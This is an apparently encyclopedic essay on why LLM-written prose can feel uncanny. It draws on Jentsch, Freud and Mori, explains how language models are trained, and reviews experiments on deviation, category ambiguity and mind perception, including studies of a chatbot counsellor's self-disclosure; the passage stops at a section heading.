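# Why machine-written text can feel unsettling, and what that feeling says about a model's tone and character

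## The uncanny, tone and character

Uncanniness is the unease people feel at something familiar yet wrong, such as a waxwork, a lifelike doll or a humanlike robot. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude came into general use, readers have described a similar unease at text written by the large language models (LLMs) behind them. The text is fluent, correct and on topic, but something about it puts them off. Some readers infer from this feeling what the model itself is like, for instance that it is cold or that it flatters.

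In *LLM Voice*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) describes beginning to suspect, partway through somebody's post, that a model wrote it. Fowler cannot always name the cause, although some stock phrases are well-known giveaways. As the suspicion grows, the wish to read on fades, "sometimes to the point of revulsion". Fowler calls this an uncanny valley of prose, borrowing a term from robotics. Software that claims to detect machine-written text is little help, because the reaction comes before Fowler would use it and would remain even if the software found no trace of a model.

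Fowler also doubts the instinct. Older people have always complained about how younger people talk, and Fowler bristles at business phrases that people have actually said, such as a new "sales motion". Part of the reaction may therefore be generational. The instinct can also miss machine-written text. Fowler noticed nothing wrong with one piece whose first draft came entirely from an LLM, though a professional editor had cleaned it up.

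### Waxworks, dolls and robots

Psychologists wrote about the uncanny long before roboticists did. In *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*, the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch (1906) started from the word *unheimlich*, literally "unhomely", which he took to describe someone who has lost their bearings in a situation. He asked which conditions produce the feeling rather than what its essence is, because people differ so much in what affects them. The most dependable condition is doubt about whether a thing is alive. In his example, a traveller in a forest sits down on a tree trunk, and the trunk moves. The traveller's terror is uncanny until they recognise the trunk as a snake, when it can become ordinary fear.

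The feeling usually goes away once the doubt is settled. Jentsch noted that wax figures are an exception. Many sensitive people still find them unpleasant after deciding that they are wax, perhaps because every closer look revives the doubt. Fowler's remark about detectors describes much the same effect in prose. Jentsch also observed that a storyteller can produce the feeling by leaving readers unsure whether a character is a human being or an automaton, as long as they don't focus on the question and try to settle it. With machine-written text, readers have the same doubt about the author.

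Thirteen years later, in *The Uncanny*, Sigmund Freud objected that doubt could not be the whole explanation. His evidence was "The Sand-Man", a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann in which a student falls in love with a clockwork doll. Freud attributed the horror not to the doll but to a figure who tears out children's eyes, and pointed out that readers are sure who this figure is by the end and find it no less uncanny. Novelty can't explain the feeling either, since many new things frighten nobody. Freud defined the uncanny as the kind of frightening thing that "leads back to what is known of old and long familiar". This could be a repressed childhood fear, or a belief that adults think they have outgrown, such as the belief that lifeless objects can come alive. His argument then turns to the castration complex, which is of little help in studying prose, but his pairing of familiarity with wrongness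 is useful. It explains why a page in an unknown script seems strange but not uncanny.

The valley in Fowler's phrase comes from Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, whose essay mentions neither Jentsch nor Freud. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori (1970) drew a curve that plots people's affinity for a thing against its human likeness. His word for this affinity, *shinwakan*, has no settled English equivalent. Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation* lists "familiarity", "likableness" and "comfort level" among the attempted translations.

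On Mori's graph of affinity against human likeness, an industrial robot, which hardly looks human, sits near the origin. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first peak. The curve then drops below zero, and near the bottom is a realistic prosthetic hand, with veins and fingernails, that passes for real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, boneless grip. The curve then climbs to a second, higher peak, where healthy people are. Movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. Mori described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, whose smile looked creepy instead of happy when slowed to half speed.

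Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, with a moderate human likeness, and not to risk trying for the second. MacDorman (2025) sums up this position in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, writing that only humanoid robots, as opposed to androids built to pass for people, win affinity without the risk of eeriness.

Mori had no ratings to plot, and no robots that looked human existed in 1970. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Kageki (2012), he traced the idea to a childhood dislike of wax figures and a similar feeling about the electronic prosthetic hands of the day. He called the valley an intuition, and advice to robot designers more than a scientific statement. The essay drew no response at first, but according to *No Place for Robots*, the concept later appeared in over ten thousand English-language articles and chapters within about a decade, and people came to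 treat it almost as a law of nature. Researchers still disagree about the valley's shape and its cause. Some attribute it to small departures from a familiar pattern, and others to the impression that a machine has feelings.

Mori's horizontal axis concerns bodies, so applying his idea to prose takes a further step. The phrase "uncanny valley of prose" suggests that readers' liking for a text rises as it becomes more humanlike, drops when it is almost human, and then recovers. Fowler's report is evidence of the unease, but it doesn't address the rise or the recovery.

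### Complaints that sound alike

Readers who call a text "off" may mean different things. Suppose a woman's father has died, and a colleague sends her a condolence letter written by a model. She may find the letter eerie because something in it seems wrong and she can't say what, even though it reads like other condolence letters and expresses the right sentiments. She may find it bland because it could have been sent to anyone after any death. She may think it insincere because it professes a grief she doesn't believe anyone felt. Or the letter may just be badly written, with muddled sentences and a metaphor that stops making sense halfway through.

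These faults need different remedies. One true detail about the father would fix the letter's blandness but might not make it less eerie, and a good editor could fix its sentences without making it any more sincere. People's own writing can have all these faults too, and greeting cards are bland without unsettling anyone.

Fowler's note mixes these reactions within a page. The revulsion belongs with eeriness, but the fading wish to read on could as easily be boredom, and the demand that a writer's humanity should shine through the prose has more to do with sincerity. Many of Fowler's colleagues are not comfortable in English, and Fowler would rather read their own clunky prose than the "smooth but soulless" version that an LLM makes of it. Clumsiness, then, is not what bothers this reader, at least, about LLM prose. It is harder to tell whether "soulless" means eerie or only bland.

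A text's subject can also unsettle people. For *Decomposing the Fundamentals of Creepy Stories*, Goel, Dharmala and colleagues (2022) collected about 123,000 stories from the discussion site Reddit, some from forums for horror stories and the rest from forums for confessions and everyday mishaps. They scored each word that occurred at least 100 times by dividing its frequency in the scary stories by its frequency in the ordinary ones. "Eyeless" scored 100. They then measured how close each noun lies to "human" in a word embedding, a map that software builds from text, with similarly used words near one another. Nouns closer to "human" tended to have higher scores, and Goel and colleagues give "clown" and "devil" as examples of the half-human nouns that horror writers favour.

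The pattern reminded Goel and colleagues of the uncanny valley. They also offer more ordinary explanations, for example that horror writers may discuss people more and avoid static things such as cars. They analyzed the stories but did not test readers, and they acknowledge that only a controlled study of readers could show whether these words frighten anyone.

Their score reflects what the stories are about, and it would be the same whether the sentences were graceful or faintly wrong. Subject and manner can work against each other. Jentsch observed that children are fond of ghost stories, and Freud noted that the ghost in Oscar Wilde's "The Canterville Ghost" loses its power to frighten as soon as the author treats it with irony. Fowler's complaint is about posts on ordinary subjects. When raters call a machine-written story "creepy", an experimenter therefore has to find out whether they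 mean the subject or the prose, and the cleanest way is to keep the subject fixed and vary the wording.

### How a language model comes by its prose

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The training program compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from sermons to bug reports. It has no manner of its own yet, and it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

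Instruction training changes that. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model learns to answer requests and also picks up the register of the examples.

In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people, or models used in their place, choose the best one. Developers often train a separate scoring model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method's strength is that nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, but it also teaches the model whatever phrasing the raters happen to like. Developers now also train models heavily on tasks with checkable results, such as programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answer regardless of how appealing it sounds.

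The prose that Fowler dislikes thus begins as an imitation of human writing, and later training pulls it towards a narrower range of examples and tastes. This history fits the phrase "familiar and yet wrong" and makes training a plausible cause of the unease, though it does not prove the connection.

### Tone, character and the developers' standards

Tone is the attitude a text's wording conveys towards its reader and subject. "Your payment is overdue" and "Just a friendly reminder about your payment!" report the same fact in different tones. Character is broader and means a model's stable dispositions across situations, such as a readiness to admit mistakes or a habit of agreeing with whoever is talking. Using the word does not imply that a model has an inner life. Tone is one visible sign of character, but it can mislead, since a single warm reply may reflect the user's warm message more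 than a lasting disposition in the model.

Tonal alignment is how well a model's tone fits both the situation and the character its developer says it should have. A breezy answer to a question about a biopsy does not fit the situation, even if the developer wants a cheerful model. A gentle answer that plays down a bad result may suit the situation but still be wrong for a model whose developer has promised candour.

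Judging that last kind of fit requires a published standard, and two large developers have one. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, subtitled "Our vision for Claude's character", describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the document in training, to produce artificial training data and to rank answers. The document therefore influences Claude's tone as well as providing a standard for judging it.

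Anthropic describes Claude's character in terms normally used for people, such as virtue and wisdom, because it expects a model that has learned from human text to reason with human concepts, and because it thinks that encouraging certain human-like qualities may be "actively desirable". Mori told robot designers to stop well short of human likeness, but Anthropic has chosen to move closer to it in character, though not in looks. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match this description, and promises to be open about the gaps.

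OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) still listed personality and style among the Spec's default behaviours. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new structure based on five values. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut most of the detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely. Of the five values, care bears most directly on tone. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes it as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for the relevant social and professional norms.

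Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The loss of the style rules still changes how critics judge tone. They could once check an answer against a written rule, but now they must more often ask whether it suited the user and the occasion. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

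### From a text to a verdict on the model

Judging a model's character from its writing involves four stages. The text has certain features, such as a stock phrase or constant cheerfulness. A reader reacts to them, then reports the reaction in a word such as "soulless" or a number on a rating scale. Finally, someone draws a conclusion about the model.

Each link can fail without the others. The sales jargon that irritated Fowler came from people. A reader who suspects a machine may recoil from wording they wouldn't notice under a friend's name, and a bored reader may tick "eerie" because the questionnaire has no box for boredom. Even an accurate report of real unease concerns one text written for one request, whereas character concerns what the model does across many.

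## Small departures from a familiar pattern

Psychologists have proposed many causes for the uncanny valley. Several, such as an evolved fear of disease, concern bodies and are hard to apply to text, but three apply more readily. The deviation account holds that uncanniness grows with distance from a familiar pattern, and grows faster the better one knows the pattern. The category ambiguity account attributes uncanniness to difficulty in deciding which of two kinds a thing belongs to. The processing difficulty account holds that people like what they can take in easily and dislike what takes effort.

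Category ambiguity is a modern version of Jentsch's doubt about whether a thing is alive. *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* (Burleigh and Schoenherr, 2015) describes the mechanism that supporters of this explanation propose. At the boundary between "human" and "non-human", there is too little evidence for either category, so the two compete, and the competition is unpleasant. Unease should therefore peak at the boundary and fall on both sides. Processing difficulty overlaps with category ambiguity, because things that are hard to classify take effort, but it also includes text that is simply hard to read, such as smudged ink or small print.

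Suppose a model writes a restaurant review. If deviation causes the unease, the review should bother people who read many restaurant reviews more than people who read few, even when everyone knows a model wrote it. If ambiguity causes it, the review should most unsettle readers who can't tell whether a person wrote it, and a clear byline should ease that feeling. If difficulty causes it, a fluent review should hardly bother anyone.

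The difficulty account does not easily explain Fowler's revulsion at fluent prose, because ease of reading is a poor explanation of why anyone would be unsettled. It can explain why other readers enjoy such prose. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which Porter and Machery found that readers liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by human poets because the machine's poems were more straightforward.

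### Sentences with displaced letters

Two psychologists at Cardiff University, Diel and Lewis (2022), ran the first experiment on the uncanniness of text, reported in *The uncanniness of written text is explained by configural deviation*. "Configural" refers to how a thing's parts are arranged. Practised readers recognise a familiar word as a whole, much as they recognise a face, and notice when one letter is slightly out of line. But a sentence has no body or mind, so if a distorted sentence is uncanny, the cause can't be something only people and animals have.

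Diel and Lewis took 15 short sentences from the Epic of Gilgamesh, such as "He eats bread", and prepared them in English, Icelandic and Babylonian cuneiform. Icelandic shares most of its letters with English, while the wedge-shaped signs of cuneiform were sure to be new to everyone. Some sentences appeared as normal, some had their letters or signs shifted and tilted, and some were blurred and faint. Fifty psychology students, aged 20 on average and about 96% female, rated how uncanny, eerie, creepy and strange each sentence was, using a separate scale from 1 to 100 for each quality.

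The table gives the rise in uncanniness over normal sentences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Language | Displaced letters or signs | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Babylonian cuneiform | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Icelandic | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| English | 0.93 | 1.15 |

The effect of displacement grew with the students' knowledge of the language, as the deviation account predicts, but the effect of blur did not. Displacement also had a modest effect in cuneiform, where Diel and Lewis had expected none. People may dislike irregularity in any row of marks, and dislike it more when the marks are familiar. English was presumably the only one of the three languages that most of the students could understand, so the study can't fully separate the effect of knowing how words look from that of knowing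 what they mean. Repeating it with Icelandic readers would help separate the two.

Blurring the sentences made them a good deal uncannier, which supports the difficulty account. To measure difficulty directly, Diel and Lewis timed the students as they retyped the English sentences. Blurred sentences took longest, and slower typing went with higher uncanniness. Displaced letters slowed the students much less, and the difference from normal sentences was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.082). Yet sentences with displaced letters were still much uncannier than normal ones. Difficulty therefore explains part of the result but probably not the effect of displacement. Diel and Lewis call the displaced sentences "just as readable" as the normal ones, which is a little too strong for a result so close to significance.

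Two more tasks tested ambiguity. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people found androgynous faces less appealing after sorting them as male or female, so Diel and Lewis made the students deal with the ambiguity before giving a rating. In one task, the students saw a word such as "key" between two others and had four seconds to choose the related one. Both answers are right if the choices are "lock" and "typewriter", but only "lock" is right if the choices are "lock" and "alcohol". The other task used sentences with phrases such as "the uncle of the fireman who criticized himself", where either man could have done the criticizing. In the unambiguous version, "the aunt of the fireman who criticized herself", only the aunt could have.

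The students agreed less about the ambiguous items and took longer over the ambiguous sentences, so the ambiguity was real. But they found ambiguous words and sentences no uncannier than plain ones (p = 0.98 and p = 0.89). Displaced letters raised uncanniness in both tasks.

The study's main limit is that Diel and Lewis distorted the shapes of letters, not style or meaning. A chatbot's letters are always regular, so if its prose deviates from anything, it does so in the choice of words, their order or the thoughts they express. Diel and Lewis point out that readers expect far less variation in letters than in what sentences say, so an odd phrase may stand out much less than a crooked "e".

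The experiment tested ambiguity about what a sentence means, such as which relative criticized himself. It is evidence against the idea that every kind of ambiguity makes text uncanny, but it doesn't address doubt about whether a human wrote the text.

Diel and Lewis also raise the possibility that deviation is unpleasant only when the familiar pattern is pleasant. They cite a 2021 study by Vogel and colleagues in which people preferred unusual members of a disliked category to typical ones. By this reasoning, an oddly worded condolence letter may unsettle readers, but they may prefer an oddly worded parking fine to a typical one.

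### Ambiguity in robots and voices

Research on robots has provided better evidence that category ambiguity is unsettling. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) showed 72 participants photographs of 30 robots and 30 people. Some were typical of their kind. Others had an atypical feature, such as a lifelike head on a mechanical body or a bionic limb on a person. A third group, meant to be hard to classify, contained very realistic androids and people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole eye. Average eeriness was 1.9 for the typical group, 5.3 for the atypical group and 4.8 for the ambiguous group. The researchers concluded that both atypical features and ambiguity provoke aversion.

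The evidence for ambiguity is weaker than these averages suggest. Among the robots, the atypical ones were much eerier than the ambiguous ones. Among the people, the ambiguous ones, who wore black lenses, were eerier than the atypical ones, who had bionic limbs. But participants rated the people in black lenses as far more atypical (6.5 against 2.2) and misclassified them only 14% of the time. Their strange eyes may have bothered participants more than any doubt about whether they were human.

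MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tried to separate the two causes by having 548 participants categorize and rate humans, animals and objects. Making some features more realistic than others strengthened the effect, but making the category harder to judge did not. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, found a similar result when they played typical, synthetic, distorted and medically impaired voices to 50 students. Neither the time students took to classify a voice as human or not nor how much they disagreed predicted how uncanny it seemed, although ambiguity did change how strongly realism affected uncanniness. The distorted and impaired voices produced a valley but the synthetic ones did not, so coming from a machine was evidently not enough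 to make a voice uncanny.

A companion experiment is harder to reconcile with the text study. In *Familiar faces rendered strange* (2016), a study of 365 participants, Chattopadhyay and MacDorman found that inconsistent realism made humans and animals eerie, but not objects. If only living things can be uncanny, sentences should not be. One answer is that few people know any ordinary object as well as they know print. On the deviation account, uncanniness depends on long practice, so an object could become uncanny to someone who had studied enough examples of it.

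Diel and Lewis tested this idea in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* (2022) using "greebles", computer-generated objects that have a body and four protruding parts. They randomly assigned 45 students to two groups. One group spent about an hour a day for five days learning to recognise individual greebles and their families, and the other had never seen a greeble. Both groups then rated how uncanny they found normal greebles and distorted ones, in which three of the four parts were out of place. The trained students rated the distorted greebles much uncannier than the normal ones (d = 1.2), while the untrained students saw hardly any difference (d = 0.14).

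The students were randomly assigned to receive the training, so this is stronger evidence for an effect of familiarity than a comparison between languages. But the trained students who did best on the final recognition test did not find the distorted greebles any uncannier than the other trained students did. Greebles also look somewhat like animals, so the training may have made them seem alive, which may have added to the unease.

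### Straight lines instead of a valley

Few natural relationships have the shape of Mori's curve. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, proposed that it is really several straight lines seen together. Uncanniness rises steadily with deviation, and the steepness of the rise depends on specialization, the skill in telling similar things apart that comes from long practice. One way to write this is

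U = b₀ + b₁·D + b₂·D·S

where U is uncanniness, D is deviation from the familiar pattern and S is the observer's specialization. The constant b₀ is the uncanniness of a normal example, b₁ is the effect of deviation on someone with no specialization, and b₂ is the extra effect that specialization adds. Each further unit of deviation therefore raises uncanniness by b₁ + b₂·S. The doctoral thesis by Diel (2023), *At the fringes of normality*, has a simpler version, in which the slope is just S.

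Take an obituary that departs from the usual form by two units, and two readers. One edits obituaries for a newspaper (S = 0.9) and the other rarely reads them (S = 0.1). With invented values of b₀ = 10, b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 20, the formula gives:

- Novice: 10 + 5·2 + 20·2·0.1 = 24
- Editor: 10 + 5·2 + 20·2·0.9 = 56

Both readers would give a normal obituary a 10. The same two units of deviation add 14 points to the novice's score and 46 to the editor's. An editor might also recognise the obituary as machine-written, but the formula doesn't depend on that.

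The lines produce a valley because people are more specialized in human faces than in robot faces. A robot's eyes can be almost anywhere without disturbing anyone, so its line is nearly flat. The line for real human faces starts low and climbs steeply. Viewers judge an android as a human face with small errors, which puts it high on the steep line. Plotting all the faces together against human likeness gives something like Mori's curve, even though each line is straight.

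Diel and Lewis tested the proposal by showing 120 students real, cartoon, drawn, computer-generated and robot faces, with the eyes and mouth of each face moved in four steps. They measured specialization by how much worse the students recognised each type of face upside down, since turning a face over disrupts practised recognition. As predicted, distortion increased uncanniness more for the types whose recognition worsened more when upside down.

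Their claim that the lines fit the data better than Mori's curve is less secure. A model with only distortion, specialization and their interaction accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings, less than the 43% for a curve based on human likeness. A version that also included the type of face and its rated human likeness beat the curve, at 46%. The upside-down penalty was statistically clear only for real and cartoon faces. The result supports the idea that specialization makes people more sensitive to distortion, but it doesn't show that this sensitivity alone can replace the valley as an explanation.

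These regressions also included a negative term for specialization, which the formula above leaves out. It means that types of face in which people specialize were less uncanny to begin with. If prose works the same way, an obituary editor may find ordinary obituaries less strange than a novice does but react more strongly to a faulty one.

### Uncanniness as surprise

In July 2026 three engineers at the University of Tokyo published a different mathematical account, which gives category ambiguity a role again. Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, start from surprise, which in information theory is the negative logarithm of how probable an observation was. Their model is Bayesian, meaning that the observer starts with expectations about each category and uses the evidence to work out which category is more likely.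 Affinity is negative surprise averaged over the possible categories:

A(y) = p(R | y) · ln p(y | R) + p(H | y) · ln p(y | H)

Here y is how human the thing looks, R is the category "robot" and H is "human". The term p(y | R) is how well "robot" accounts for that appearance, and p(R | y) is the probability that the thing is a robot, given the appearance. Each category is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance v, so that

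ln p(y | c) = −½ ln(2πv) − (y − μ)² / 2v

where c stands for either category. The variance adds up how much variety the observer expects in the category and how imprecisely the observer sees the thing.

In the example that Honda and colleagues plot, a typical robot is at 0 and a typical human at 10. The variances are 12 for robots and 3 for humans, and both categories are equally likely at the outset. For an android at 6, the calculation runs as follows:

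- As a robot: −½ ln(2π·12) − 36/24 = −2.161 − 1.500 = −3.661
- As a human: −½ ln(2π·3) − 16/6 = −1.468 − 2.667 = −4.135
- Probability that it is a robot: e^(−3.661) / (e^(−3.661) + e^(−4.135)) = 0.616
- Affinity: 0.616 · (−3.661) + 0.384 · (−4.135) = −3.84

The same steps give −2.16 for the typical robot and −1.51 for the typical human, so the android is in a valley between them. Familiarity matters here too, because a well-known category can have a smaller variance. A departure of 3 units from the mean adds 0.375 to surprise when the variance is 12, and 1.5 when it is 3. The added surprise grows with the square of the distance, whereas Diel and Lewis use straight lines.

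Honda and colleagues tested the model on 33 adults, using images that blended robot and human faces. Familiarity ratings dipped for the intermediate blends, and blurring the blends made the dip shallower, as the model predicts for imprecise observation. The researchers also blurred the robot image that participants saw beforehand, to make expectations about robots vaguer. The model predicted that this would raise familiarity ratings for the intermediate blends, but it did not.

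Blurring made faces more familiar in the Tokyo study but made sentences more uncanny in the Cardiff study. Familiarity and uncanniness are different ratings, but the results probably differ because blur hides small flaws in a face, whereas it makes a sentence harder to read. Skimming may be a closer equivalent to blurring a face, since a reader who skims can get the gist and miss the flaws.

Honda and colleagues present the valley as support for category ambiguity, which the 2022 text study found to have no effect. The worked case suggests a way to reconcile the two. If the observer learned that the android was a robot, its affinity would be −3.66, barely better than the −3.84 it has while the observer is unsure. If it turned out to be a human, affinity would fall to −4.13. Affinity is low mostly because the android fits both categories poorly, and hardly at all because the observer doesn't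 know which one is right. The ambiguous sentences about the fireman fit both of their readings well, so on this model they should cause little surprise, and the students found them no uncannier than plain sentences.

The model was built for robots, with a single scale of human likeness, and applying it to prose requires deciding what y measures. Word-by-word predictability is an obvious candidate, but it may wrongly predict how readers react. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared the endings that people and models wrote for the same stories, using a language model to estimate how uncertain each next word was. The models' endings had less uncertainty than the professionals'. If affinity simply fell as words became harder to predict, readers should feel more affinity for the models' endings. Such prose may instead depart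 from the familiar pattern by taking fewer unexpected turns than readers are used to.

### What a test of prose style would need

An experiment on style would therefore first have to define the familiar pattern and a way to measure distance from it. Researchers could, for instance, take a large set of human-written film reviews and record how often unexpected words occur, how much sentence length varies and how the reviews end. They could then write several versions of one review, with the same opinions and facts, that depart from these norms by increasing amounts, some by being too predictable and others by being too odd.

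Every version would need correct spelling and grammar and a similar reading time, or differences in difficulty could explain the result. The researchers would have to tell all readers the same thing about the author and ask who they thought wrote the text, since some would guess for themselves. The rating scales should include "dull" alongside "eerie" and "strange".

The study would need readers who differ in how well they know film reviews, and the researchers should measure those readers' experience with chatbots separately. Fowler prefers their own clunky prose to a model's smooth version, which shows why the choice of norm matters when measuring deviation. The clunky version probably deviates more from published English, but someone whose colleagues often write in a second language may be used to it. The deviation account predicts that text will feel more uncanny the further it is from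 the pattern a reader knows, and that this feeling will rise faster for practised readers of reviews than for novices. If both groups' ratings rose equally fast, the account would fail for style, even if it holds for the shapes of letters.

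## Text that speaks as if its author had feelings

Few people would find "I know exactly how you feel" strange in a letter from a friend, but some readers recoil when a chatbot writes it. The deviation account can't explain this difference by wording alone, because the wording is the same.

The mind perception account can explain why text that expresses feelings unsettles readers. It starts from research showing that people judge minds on two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger, fear or joy. People credit adult humans with plenty of both, but usually credit machines with some agency and hardly any experience.

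According to the account, the reader sees words that normally come from someone who feels something and takes them as a sign of experience. But the reader also knows or suspects that a machine wrote the text, and believes that machines can't feel. This conflict is unpleasant. Because it depends on what the reader believes about the author, the same sentence should be eerier under a machine's name than under a person's.

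The account leaves open how far the reader believes the words. A reader who half believes them may sense a mind where there shouldn't be one, much as Jentsch's traveller did when the tree trunk moved. A reader who doesn't believe them at all may just find them fake. Both might call the text creepy, but for different reasons. The people who attribute the most feeling to the machine should be the most unsettled if belief causes the unease, and the least unsettled if disbelief does.

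### The computer that could feel hunger

*Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) tested whether a machine needs a human appearance to be unnerving. In the study, 45 people answered a questionnaire about an imaginary supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another read that it could plan ahead and act with self-control, and a third read that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Everyone then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 5.

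The ordinary computer averaged 1.22 and the one with agency 1.36, a difference too small to be reliable. The computer with feelings averaged 3.27, though nobody had seen a face or body. Gray and Wegner concluded that any machine may be unnerving if people believe it can feel, and gave "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions" as an example.

The effect is very large, but each group had only about 15 people, and the description may have raised other worries, since a powerful computer that is hungry and afraid could seem dangerous or pitiable. Chatbots seldom mention hunger, and mostly express sympathy or enthusiasm. The participants were also told as fact that the computer had feelings, whereas someone who reads "I'm so sad to hear that" has to decide whether to believe it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people find a feeling machine eerie, but it is weak evidence about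 how they react when they don't believe a machine's claims to have feelings.

In another of their experiments, people watched a 12-second video of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. Those who saw its face were more uneasy than those who saw only the wiring at its back (1.77 against 1.32). They also credited it with more experience but no more agency, and in a statistical analysis the perceived experience appeared to explain part of the unease. Most people who saw the face still rated their unease near the bottom of the scale.

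A third experiment tested the reverse case with a picture of a man. People found him more unnerving when they read that he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when they read that he couldn't plan or make goals (1.98) or that he was quite normal (1.88). A condolence letter signed by a colleague might therefore unsettle its reader if the writer seems to feel nothing, which is the opposite of what can make a chatbot's sympathy unsettling.

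One of Gray and Wegner's own results is hard to reconcile with the account. They asked 28 other people how well various mental capacities describe typical humans and typical computers. The ratings for humans and computers differed about as much for agency as for experience, so people's stated beliefs don't explain why only experience was unnerving. Gray and Wegner suggest that people have deeper expectations, centred on experience, that such ratings miss. They also acknowledge that mind perception can't be the only cause of the uncanny valley, since monkeys show the effect too.

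### One scene with different authors

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) came closer to the problem of machine-written text by keeping the words fixed and changing only what people believed about their source. In virtual reality, 92 participants watched the same recorded scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional and empathic conversation. Some participants believed that people controlled the characters, and others that a computer did. The researchers also varied whether the characters supposedly followed a script or acted on their own.

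Participants found the characters eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences. Ratings of the characters' human likeness and attractiveness did not differ significantly, so appearance is unlikely to explain the difference. Stein and Ohler attribute the eeriness to the idea of a machine with emotions and social understanding, and suggest that such a machine may threaten people's sense that humans are special.

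However, the study's design doesn't separate experience from agency. An AI that acts on its own has more agency than one that follows a script, and participants may have disliked its independence more than its apparent feelings. Believing that a character is autonomous also changes the meaning of its emotional lines. The sympathy in a scripted line can be the writer's, as it is in a film, but if the machine produced the line itself, any sympathy would have to be the machine's.

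Other researchers doubt that perceived minds matter much. Jang, Lee and Song (2026) review the dispute in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* They cite studies in which people found robots eerier when the robots were described as able to feel than when they were described as able to plan. Against these, they cite a 2024 meta-regression by MacDorman, which pooled the results of many studies and checked which features of the studies went with larger or smaller effects. MacDorman found that a robot's physical appearance often affected eeriness more strongly than the ability to feel ascribed to it. When participants could see the robot as well as read about its mind, the description had a negligible effect.

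A paragraph about a robot's inner life may thus disturb people mainly when they have nothing else to judge the robot by. But readers of a chatbot's prose are often in that position, because they have no face or body to look at. MacDorman accepts that mind perception remains important for AI without a body and will probably matter more as AI advances. The objection is therefore weaker for text than for robots, but that alone doesn't show that claims to have feelings make text eerie.

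### A counsellor with troubles of its own

Jang, Lee and Song varied what a machine said about itself and how it looked. In their experiment, 193 Korean university students each had one short session with Cure, which the researchers presented as a prototype AI counsellor. The session covered academic stress, relationships and time management. Cure's messages were prewritten, and students chose their replies from prewritten options. Half of the students saw Cure pictured as a faceless robotic device, while the others saw a stock photograph of a woman.

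Cure also varied in how much it disclosed about itself. With no disclosure, it described problems in general terms, saying for example that many people struggle to move forward because of high expectations. With low disclosure, it said that students it had counselled had the same struggle and had told it they felt overwhelmed and frustrated. With high disclosure, it said, "I have also felt held back by high expectations."

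The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. Jang and colleagues adjusted the averages for how much agency and experience each student had attributed to AI counsellors beforehand. "Social presence" is the sense of being with someone, and "human-likeness" comes from a questionnaire with word pairs such as fake–natural and machine-like–human-like.

| | Robot: none | Robot: low | Robot: high | Photo: none | Photo: low | Photo: high |
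|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Trust | 4.12 | 4.37 | 3.60 | 3.19 | 3.83 | 4.26 |
| Social presence | 2.76 | 3.45 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| Authenticity | 3.89 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 2.88 | 3.47 | 3.86 |
| Human-likeness | 3.13 | 4.24 | 3.26 | 2.65 | 3.28 | 3.34 |

With the robot picture, intimacy rose at low disclosure and fell at high disclosure, and both changes were statistically significant. With the photograph, intimacy was highest at high disclosure. Trust and authenticity followed the same patterns, though with the robot picture no two levels of disclosure differed reliably on either measure. Social presence peaked at low disclosure with both pictures, though with the photograph the drop from low to high disclosure was not significant.

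Jang and colleagues explain the pattern with the mind perception account. They argue that when something that looks like a machine claims to have deep feelings, the claim conflicts with people's belief that machines don't feel. When it looks human, there is no conflict, and disclosure brings people closer, as it does between friends. Students rated Cure's remarks about equally inappropriate in every condition, which counts against a simpler explanation the team considered, that a counsellor shouldn't talk about its own troubles in a first session.

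### Weaknesses in the counselling result

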